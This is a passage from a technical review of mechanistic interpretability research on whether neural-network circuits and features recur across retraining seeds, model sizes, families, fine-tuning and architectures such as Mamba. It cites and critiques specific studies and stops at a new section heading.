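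f(z | x, y) = − Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs of b and b′, ρ gives the matrix for a rearrangement, and a is a fixed vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the rearrangement that changes nothing, so the first factor is bᵀb′. This is positive only when b and b′ are the same vector, and then the ReLU factor is zero. For all other pairs bᵀb′ is negative, and the minus sign makes their contribution favour z. The network therefore contains the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described, and because these matrices only shuffle a finite set of vectors, the neurons take the few values that Stander and colleagues saw.

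To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that reads a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation fits badly, the guarantee is weak but still true. For the group of five objects, the program ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee on their own. The evidence for the explanation is weaker in the other 55% of networks, but they may still use the same algorithm, because noise in the weights can also weaken a guarantee.

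The dispute doesn't change the finding that circuits vary between refits, because each circuit in the newer account still belongs to one representation. The refits perform the same operation and, as far as anyone can tell, follow the same general scheme, but they use different features. The claim that they share an algorithm is less certain than it seemed in 2023, because two careful teams described that algorithm differently.

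### Neurons that respond to the same inputs

Researchers cannot yet work out a whole language model, so they compare individual parts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared neurons across five training runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one run, the study measured how strongly its activity correlated with that of every neuron in the other four runs over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match from each.

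For a baseline, they replaced each layer of neurons in the other models with random mixtures of those neurons and searched for best matches again. A neuron's score is

excess correlation = average over the other refits of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its score is above 0.5, but acknowledges that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified (about 1.3%), compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160m.

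Most of the universal neurons have a clear interpretation. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, another is active in medical text, and another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050. They are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. The matching neurons in the other training runs tend to be at a similar depth.

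These few neurons match individually, responding to the same inputs in each trained model. The remaining neurons could still represent the same features despite the low percentages, because most neurons respond to several features and two training runs could spread the same features across neurons in different mixtures. Those neurons would then have no close match, even if all their features did.

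### Attention heads in 1,210 models

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (February 2026) is the largest study of attention heads across refits. It covers 26 configurations. Twenty-four of them combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. The researchers trained 50 refits of each on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, trained with Adam and with AdamW. The researchers trained five refits of each on 9 billion tokens.

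The study compares attention patterns, the tables that show how much each token attends to each earlier one. This avoids the problem of rotation, because the share of attention from the seventh token to the third means the same thing in every refit. Let Aᵢ(p) be the pattern of head i on prompt p, written as one long list of numbers. The best match for head i in refit n is

s(i, n) = max over heads j in the same layer of [average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼ(p))]

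The cosine is 1 when two patterns are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The head's stability is the average of s(i, n) over all the other refits.

As an invented example, suppose the layer has three heads and there are two other refits. In the first refit, the three candidate heads have average cosines of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so the best match is 0.9. In the second, they have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, so the best match is 0.6. The head's stability is the mean of the two best matches, (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

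In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the output. In all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Heads in the middle layers also differed most from the other heads in their layer.

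Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. A head's depth is therefore a useful but rough guide to which layer its counterpart will be in.

AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, made heads clearly more stable than Adam did in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks. In the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks it made little difference. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser, so training recipes with similar performance can differ in how repeatable their heads are.

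The researchers suspect that growing weights cause the instability. Layers with larger query weights, which help to set where a head attends, tended to be less stable in 25 of 26 configurations. However, eight of those configurations have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always +1 or −1. In the 8-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.84 to −0.03. The AdamW result is better evidence because it comes from changing the optimiser while keeping the architecture the same.

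The residual stream appeared more similar across training runs than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since the outputs of different heads can add up to similar totals. But the stream was measured with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, which are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little.

The study also reports that unstable heads matter more in later layers. The researchers ablated each head of one refit and, within each layer, correlated the loss of performance with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to fall from earlier to later layers. With only 8 to 16 heads in each layer, this is weak evidence, though it justifies further investigation. If the trend is real, it would be a problem for a taxonomy, because some of the heads most worth classifying would be the hardest to find again when the model is retrained.

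### What the stability score leaves out

The stability score compares heads' attention patterns, not their outputs, so it could match a name mover with a negative name mover. It could also match two unrelated heads that both attend mostly to the first token.

Different heads can get fairly high scores on short prompts. Consider one head that spreads its attention evenly over the text so far and another that always attends to the previous token. On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

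√((1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The study found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may simply be due to this lower background. The main experiment used prompts of roughly 15 to 80 tokens, for which these two heads would score between 0.47 and 0.25. A stability of 0.70 is well above that.

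Taking the best match raises the background further, and raises it more with 16 candidates than with 8. This could explain why the gap between stable and unstable layers was a little smaller in models with 16 heads per layer. It may also contribute to the dip in the middle layers, where a head without a true counterpart has no close substitute. In layers whose heads resemble one another, almost any head is a good match. A baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons would help separate these effects.

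Several heads in one refit can also match the same head in another. If one refit has two previous-token heads and another has only one, both heads in the first can match that one and get a high score. The study therefore measures whether a kind of attention recurs, which is half of what defines a role. It does not count the heads in each role or check how they are connected.

### The same roles in different heads

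Refits do differ in how many heads fill a role. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four refits of a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. Earlier work had already identified the heads involved in induction. In the table, 0:1 means head 1 of the first layer, counting from zero:

| Refit | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
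|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every refit has all three roles, but no two have the same set of heads. Comparing refits 1 and 4 by head number would show little in common, although both have two previous-token heads and two induction heads. This is the clearest evidence here that roles in a language-model circuit recur across seeds, but it comes from a very small model and a simple circuit.

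Wang and colleagues also compared how the refits developed. For each head and each token in a sample of text, they estimated whether the head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they reduced to two dimensions to map the tokens. In all four refits, the same kinds of token fell in the same regions, with tokens that induction can predict on one side and word endings on the other. The researchers call this shared layout a body plan.

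The resemblance between the maps was judged mainly by eye, and the method that draws them can distort distances. In the refit that was studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation. It runs from tokens that most heads help to predict to tokens whose prediction most heads hinder. With so much variation along one line, the maps' similar shapes are less surprising.

The refits developed this layout in somewhat different ways. All four formed a separate region for spaces that follow other spaces, which the researchers call the spacing fin. These tokens broke away from the rest of the map in refits 1 and 2, and later rejoined it in refit 1, but they never broke away in refits 3 and 4. Nobody has traced the circuit behind this region, so it is unclear whether the difference matters to the computation.

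### Refits as rotations of one another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the stronger claim that refits compute the same function in residual-stream coordinates that differ by a rotation. The evidence comes from a two-layer model of about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and from nine refits of Pythia-70m.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one refit and used it to reconstruct the activations of another. The measure is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. In most inner layers the result was below zero. McCann then fitted the rotation R that minimises

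‖A₂R − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ contain the two refits' activations on the same text, with one row per token. With the activations rotated in this way, explained variance rose to between 0.97 and 0.99 in the bracket model and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia-70m.

The rotations looked random. In d dimensions, a random rotation is on average about √(2d) away from no rotation, which is 32.00 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, and the measured average was 31.99. A direction found in one refit therefore can't be used in another without first aligning the two.

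A high score does not yet show that the refits have the same features, because it may mean only that the rotation lined up the main directions of variation. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. Fitting a rotation between two unrelated models would probably also give a random-looking result.

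A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both refits. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was almost zero before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers part of the match between features, but far from all.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the theory. The directions that the autoencoders use to write their reconstructions matched closely across Pythia-70m refits without being rotated into alignment, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. If the refits differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training.

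The components matched less well than the activations. In the bracket model, McCann searched over orderings of heads and neurons and over rotations, but the refits' weights differed by more than 250 times the preset limit. McCann also used one refit to predict how much ablating each of ten components would hurt the other refits. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these refits shared their input and output weights and gave almost identical answers. The refits performed the same operation and represented some of the same information, but distributed the computation differently across their components.

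### Similar accuracy, different answers

Ordinary language models do not always give the same answers when they are retrained. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs at each of five sizes, including the originals. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

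Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across refits of the same size, with two exceptions. To see whether the refits also chose the same answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, this means two refits choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, probably because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers.

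Small models' answers to many of these questions are guesses, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing rather than from different circuits. Two retrained models with equal accuracy may still behave differently on a given prompt, so a comparison of their circuits should start with prompts on which both give the same answer.

Their internal representations were more consistent. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information from each model's activations, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text. The results were similar across seeds and improved at about the same points in training. This suggests that the models encode similar information, but they could compute it with different circuits.

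The two exceptions were among the ten refits of the 410-million-parameter model. Their training became unstable and their performance dropped suddenly. Well before that, statistics of their weights had begun to diverge from those of the other refits. Someone who compared only two or three refits could easily include one of these and mistake a failed run for ordinary variation.

van der Wal and colleagues left the comparison of circuits to future work. None of these studies extracted a complete circuit from every refit of a language model and then tested whether the roles and wiring carried over. The public PolyPythias runs would allow this for a task that the models can do, such as copying a word from a list, with several extractions from each refit.

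## Do circuits recur across training time, model size and model family?

Retraining a model with a new seed leaves its size, training text and developer's recipe unchanged. Models differ in all three in practice, and developers often keep training a model after releasing it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied how circuits in the Pythia models vary with training time and model size in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Later work has mostly compared models from different developers, and the results have been less consistent.

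### When the heads appear

Pythia suits this kind of study because its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model while training it on 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and picking a pronoun ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he"). In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. They tested only behaviour in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, because extracting circuits would have taken too much compute.

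The relevant heads formed early, and at similar times in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training. Copy-suppression heads formed in the same period, though their speed and strength varied more. The models learned Greater-Than immediately after the induction heads formed, and the Mary-and-John task as the name movers formed or shortly afterwards.

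Larger models did not always learn faster. On the Mary-and-John task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as fast as Pythia-160m. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the heads form limits how fast any model can learn the task.

The shared timing may depend more on the training text than on model size. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, and Tigges and colleagues mention a theory that models learn skills in order of how often those skills help predict the training text. A family trained on different text could therefore follow a different schedule.

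### Heads change jobs while the roles remain

Heads that fill these roles early in training often lose them later. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 (counting from zero) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took it on. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same. Self-repair might explain how the model compensates, but Tigges and colleagues did not test this.

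To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, they used path patching on the Mary-and-John circuit. At each of its three steps they computed

score = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads that feed that step

The first score covers the name movers and copy-suppression heads that act directly on the output. The second covers the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers, and the third covers the induction and duplicate-token heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads. Once the circuit had formed, all three scores stayed fairly level in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and the first was above 70%.

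This is good evidence that heads with the known roles continued to account for most of the circuit's effect. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit, because a score of 50% means that half the effect comes from unclassified heads, which could change without lowering the score. The tests for the roles were also lenient. A head that affected the output needed to score only 10% on the copying test to count as a name mover.

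Pythia-160m did not use duplicate-token heads in this circuit, while the larger models did. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia mostly helped with the task, because they lowered the logit of the wrong name. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding heads lowered the logit of the correct name. The heads perform the same operation in both cases, so a catalogue that defined their role by its effect on this task would list one role as two.

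### Larger models, larger circuits

Circuits had more components in larger models. Averaged over checkpoints, the correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72 for both the Mary-and-John task and subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than correlation is significant. The trend is still plausible, since Pythia-2.8b has 1,024 attention heads and Pythia-70m has 48. Tigges and colleagues think that more heads share each role in larger models, so a catalogue entry should not specify how many heads a role has.

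The set of components in a circuit also tended to change less over training in larger models, although the pronoun circuits sometimes changed a lot even late in training. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated extractions from the same weights agreed less in larger Pythia models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that study compared connections, while Tigges and colleagues compared components, which are a coarser unit. Some of the difference between two checkpoints will also be extraction noise.

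Tigges and colleagues note two limits on their conclusions. Their tasks had to be simple enough for small models to do, and harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms. All their models came from one family, with the same architecture and training set-up.

### One task in three model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. All three models give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on nearly every prompt.

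Xu sorted heads by where they attend, using the roles from the GPT-2 small circuit, and then ablated each group. The table shows how many percentage points this added to or took from the share of prompts on which the right name was the model's top prediction:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover (top five) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
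| S-inhibition (top five) | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different kind of head. Xu found similar differences between models on Greater-Than, on continuing a sequence, and on recalling which person lives in which city. Ablating the heads that looked specific to Greater-Than lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 69 points, but OLMo's by only 1 point and OLMoE's by 5.

Xu's results differ from those of Tigges and colleagues, even though Pythia 1B falls within the range of sizes they studied. Part of the difference comes from Xu choosing name movers by their attention alone. Negative name movers also attend to "Mary", so ablating a group that contained both kinds could easily have little effect, or even improve performance. Redundancy probably matters too. When Xu ablated the name movers and the S-inhibition heads of Pythia 1B together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the average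 logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had a slightly higher logit on average.

The choice of metric also exaggerates the disagreement. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads hardly changed which name the model ranked first, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore contributed to the task in all three models, even though they appear to do nothing in the table's results for OLMoE.

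In a side result, Xu reports that GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher probability on only 57% of prompts. This is hard to believe, because Wang and colleagues found that it does so on over 99% of theirs. Some detail of Xu's prompts or scoring may not have suited GPT-2. With these reservations, the experiments show that the relative importance of the roles does not carry over from one family to another. It is less clear whether the families use different algorithms, because Xu did not trace how the heads connect.

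Numerical comparison is a clearer case of different implementations. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper listed at ICLR 2026, studied this task in several model families, using models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The Qwen models had a highly consistent circuit across sizes, in which a small set of attention heads writes the signal needed for the task. In the other families, the relevant information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, much of their training text and most of their recipe, so any of these could explain why the Qwen circuits are so consistent.

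### A similarity figure to disregard

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports a more optimistic estimate, with circuits for addition modulo 113 having a structural similarity of 52–82% across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. But the paper's table gives 68–82% for this task, and the 82% compares two sizes of Llama rather than two model families.

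The method has more serious problems than this inconsistency. The percentages are Jaccard indices for connections, computed after pairing features whose activations correlate. This pairing also raises the similarity of unrelated circuits, but Uddin and colleagues give no chance baseline. They also leave attention heads out of the circuits, although a transformer needs attention to bring the two numbers together. They measure faithfulness by dividing the circuit's accuracy by the full model's, but they don't show that the full models can do the task. A circuit with chance accuracy would get a perfect score if the full model's accuracy were also at chance.

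Finally, they describe the circuits as using frequencies that correspond to divisors of 113. But 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself. The similarity figures are therefore not evidence for or against recurrence.

### Comparing models of different shapes

Models from different families rarely have the same number of layers or heads. A common workaround is to compare layers by relative depth, so that layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 16 of 32, but this can mislead. According to *What, Where, and How*, features for the structure of program code are concentrated in early layers in a DeepSeek model and in late layers in a Qwen model. The paper therefore compares which concepts two models share separately from where each model keeps them, since a single similarity score would mix the two.

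In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) extracted circuits for ten tasks in each of five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3. Within each model, they ran every circuit on all ten tasks, giving each circuit a profile of ten faithfulness scores. They then grouped circuits with similar profiles and checked whether different models produced the same groups. This let them compare models without matching layers or heads.

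For this they used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree. Like Cohen's kappa, it is corrected for chance, so random groupings score 0 on average and perfect agreement scores 1. The average over the ten pairs of models was 0.45 to 0.63, depending on the number of groups, but individual pairs ranged from 0.20 to 1.00.

Arithmetic circuits generally transferred poorly to language tasks, as did language circuits to arithmetic. Circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words were similar, even though their tokens have nothing in common. Some of the circuits are doubtful, because the smallest Qwen3 model correctly answered only 43% of the subject–verb agreement questions and 30% of the category questions.

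This method compares how models divide up their work. Two models could produce the same groups because each uses one circuit for both digits and words, yet add the numbers in different ways. The method is most useful as a first check, because a large difference in the groups would show that the models are organised differently before anyone tries to match their heads.

### Features match better than wiring

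Features from sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activity on the same text correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models, for example whether features close together in the first had partners close together in the second. As a baseline, they paired features at random.

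They found high similarity between the middle layers of the models. But the method only works when both models split text into the same tokens, so their main comparisons were within families, such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They also discarded pairs of features that responded mainly to things like punctuation, and pairs with no keyword in common among the tokens that activated them most. The result therefore applies only to features that have a good match, and does not show what share of all features have one. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the similarity persists across a fourfold difference in size, with results from two model families.

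Newer methods work on models from different families with different tokenizers. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary of features for four models of about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which translate its activations into the shared features and back. To handle the different tokenizers, the researchers split the text at points where a token ends in all four models.

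The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate autoencoders did. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same token, an average of 59 were common to all four models. For a typical feature, the correlation between its activity in two models was 0.785.

Training partly produced this agreement, because it rewarded features that let one model's activations reconstruct another's. Ognev and colleagues therefore left out one model at a time, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the missing model. The frozen dictionary worked about 98% as well for the missing model as that model's own autoencoder. This is a better test, although the new encoder also learned from the features found in the other models.

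Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, obtained a similar result after mapping four models' activations into a common space. For any two models, about 24 of the 32 most active features on the same input were the same (a Jaccard index of about 0.6). Pairs that included OLMo, which they added only after training the dictionary, overlapped just as much.

The features are more alike across models in what they mean than in what they do. In the experiments by Ognev and colleagues, scores for how clearly a written description fits a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models. Two scores for how the feature functions, one based on the model's input and one on its output, correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. Amplifying the same feature usually pushed all four models towards the same concept, but the details differed. These results all come from English text and from one depth,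 about 85% of the way through each model.

These results fit the evidence about circuits fairly well. Two families can share many concepts and still connect them differently, just as the Qwen models and the others all handle numbers but prepare the comparison in different places. Matching features across families therefore helps name the nodes of two circuits, but researchers still need to test the connections between those nodes separately.

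### Circuits after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions or mathematics. Because it starts from the existing weights, researchers can compare each head with the same-numbered head after fine-tuning, which they can't do between separately trained models.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text mentions, in a 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned versions of it. Fine-tuning on mathematics had made the model much better at this. All versions used primarily the same circuit, which tracks the position of the correct item. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit with the weights of the fine-tuned versions, it did better than the whole original model. The improvement came mainly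 from better handling of the position information.

So fine-tuning strengthened the circuit instead of replacing it, at least for this ability. The model could already do the task before fine-tuning, and new circuits may be more likely when fine-tuning teaches a new ability. The limited feature-level evidence agrees. Ognev and colleagues attached an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 to their frozen dictionary, which they had built only from base models. The dictionary reconstructed the tuned model's activations as well as a dedicated autoencoder did.

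Fine-tuned models may keep their heads in the same roles only because fine-tuning is short. The role changes in Pythia-160m happened over tens of billions of tokens. If a model were trained further on that scale, different heads could take over the roles even if the algorithm stayed the same.

### How far findings from small models reach

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues made an early attempt to trace a circuit in a much larger model, studying how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Xu summarises the study as finding that the same task uses different specific heads. One would expect this even if the circuit were the same, because head numbers are arbitrary.

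Several roles first described in small models also occur in large ones. Llama models with 70 billion parameters contain both the operation heads that Elhelo and Geva identified and the arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. But a role can persist while its importance changes. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered for few-shot learning in their smallest model but hardly at all in models with over a billion parameters.

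A small model is therefore useful for discovering roles but poorly suited to measuring how much each one contributes. Someone who knows the Mary-and-John circuit from Pythia-160m could reasonably look for name movers and S-inhibition heads in a larger model, but would miss the duplicate-token heads if they looked only for roles found in the small model. In a model from another family, they should also search all layers, test what the heads write as well as where they attend, and ablate roles both individually and together.

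Harder abilities are more difficult to compare, because a small model that cannot do a task has no circuit for it. The circuit comparisons between families described here mostly use single-step tasks, and all but the unreliable one stop at 9 billion parameters. For longer reasoning, researchers would have to start by comparing models large enough to do it.

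## Do circuits recur across architectures?

The language models compared so far are all transformers, so even the most different of them have attention heads that can be matched. A state space model such as Mamba has no attention heads, so it cannot share components with a transformer, but the two may still perform the same operation or connect the operation's steps in the same way. To find out, researchers have to track where each model stores information, whatever components it uses.

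### State space models and short convolutions

A transformer keeps activations for every earlier token, and later positions can attend to any of them. A state space model instead keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates once per token:

sₜ = aₜ · sₜ₋₁ + bₜ · xₜ

yₜ = cₜ · sₜ + d · xₜ

Here xₜ is the input at position t, sₜ is the state after the model has processed that input, and yₜ is the output. The factor aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state is kept. bₜ sets how the new input enters the state, cₜ sets what is read from the state to produce the output, and d sets how much of the input passes straight to the output. In Mamba, aₜ, bₜ and cₜ depend on the current input, so the model can keep a name in its state while it processes less useful words. Each layer runs many such updates in parallel. The state has a fixed size, which keeps the computation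 per token constant as the text gets longer but limits how much the model can recall exactly.

Before the update, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which mixes the last few positions:

xₜ = w₀zₜ + w₁zₜ₋₁ + w₂zₜ₋₂ + w₃zₜ₋₃

Here zₜ is the layer's own input at position t, and the layer applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. This convolution covers four positions (a kernel width of 4). Its weights are the same for every text, so it can always fetch the previous token but cannot search for a particular word. After the update, the layer multiplies the result by a gate that depends only on the current position and adds the product to the residual stream. Mamba has no separate MLP blocks.

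### Where small models store a pair

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi et al., 2025) trained small models of several architectures on associative recall. In this task, the model reads key-value pairs and then one of the keys again, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". It should answer with that key's value, here "3". The main experiment used two-layer models, 32 pairs per prompt and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values.

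To identify the mechanism, the researchers corrupted the key by replacing the first "C", which left the final "C" with nothing to match. They then restored the original activation at a single position between the two layers and measured the probability of "3". There were three positions to try:

- The value ("3"). If restoring this position brings the answer back, the first layer has already copied the key to its value, as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit.
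- The query (the final "C"). If this works, the first layer has already looked up the answer.
- The key (the first "C"). If this works, the second layer does the lookup.

The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the largest models. Based is an architecture that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. DeltaNet and Hyena are also alternatives to standard attention.

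| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The transformer and Based store the association at the value, while Mamba finishes the lookup by the end of its first layer. The best models of the three architectures had accuracies of 100%, 99% and 91%. When trained with only one layer as a check, the transformer failed but Mamba reached 96%.

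Mamba's single layer contains both steps of induction. Mamba failed to learn the task without a convolution or with a kernel width of 1. Its accuracy jumped at width 2, the smallest that lets a position receive information from the previous token. Arora and colleagues then restored only the convolution's output and found that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, information about "C" had moved to the next key, "F". A kernel of width 4 at "F" covers both the key "C" and its value "3", so the convolution can combine them there and pass the pair to the state, from which the final "C" retrieves the answer.

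Combining the pair only at "F" is probably not essential. Mamba could learn the task with a kernel of width 2, which cannot reach from "F" back to "C", presumably by combining the pair at "3" instead.

Keys and values are always adjacent in this task, which suits a convolution. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall, which generates text from a random grammar and varies the number of tokens between a key and its value. Their English analogy is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John". The transformer and Based again stored the association mainly at the value, and Mamba again retrieved it directly.

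On this task, however, Mamba performed well without its convolutions. The largest model without them scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Restoring the value position now recovered most of its performance, so it had learned the same two-layer arrangement as the transformer. A model with a fixed-size state can therefore learn either arrangement, depending on the task and the other components in its layers.

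The researchers trained tiny models on one task each. For each setting, they analysed the model trained with the best learning rate instead of repeating the training several times. The experiments show what an architecture can learn, but a model trained on ordinary text might learn something else.

### Features and induction in trained language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of ordinary text, so architecture is the main difference between them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most with it over a million tokens.

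The average best correlation across architectures was 0.74. Autoencoder training is partly random, so even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model had an average of only 0.81. Two Pythia models trained with different seeds had an average of 0.76. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 therefore appears even when the language model stays the same. Retraining the model lowers the average by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02.

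The last figure may be slightly too small because Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. Each Pythia feature therefore had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia, which makes a high best match more likely. Individual features also varied around the average. For 90% of them, the best match in Mamba differed from the best match in the retrained Pythia by between −0.22 and +0.14.

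The baselines don't correct for features that are easy to match. The features with correlations close to 1 were mostly active on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, which any model with that tokenizer is likely to represent. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The matched features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 3 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 6 of Mamba.

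Wang and colleagues also traced induction in Mamba-130M with path patching. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley was" and later "Mrs" again, a previous-token head in a transformer records "Mrs" at the position of "Dursley". In Mamba, the important information enters the state of layer 17 one position later, at "was", where the convolution has combined "Mrs" with "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the model retrieves "Dursley" from that state.

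Arora and colleagues found the same one-position shift in their small models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures use the same induction algorithm. Their evidence supports the claim that the steps occur in the same order, but they compared the circuits only qualitatively and do not know what the shift is for.

### Names and facts in Mamba

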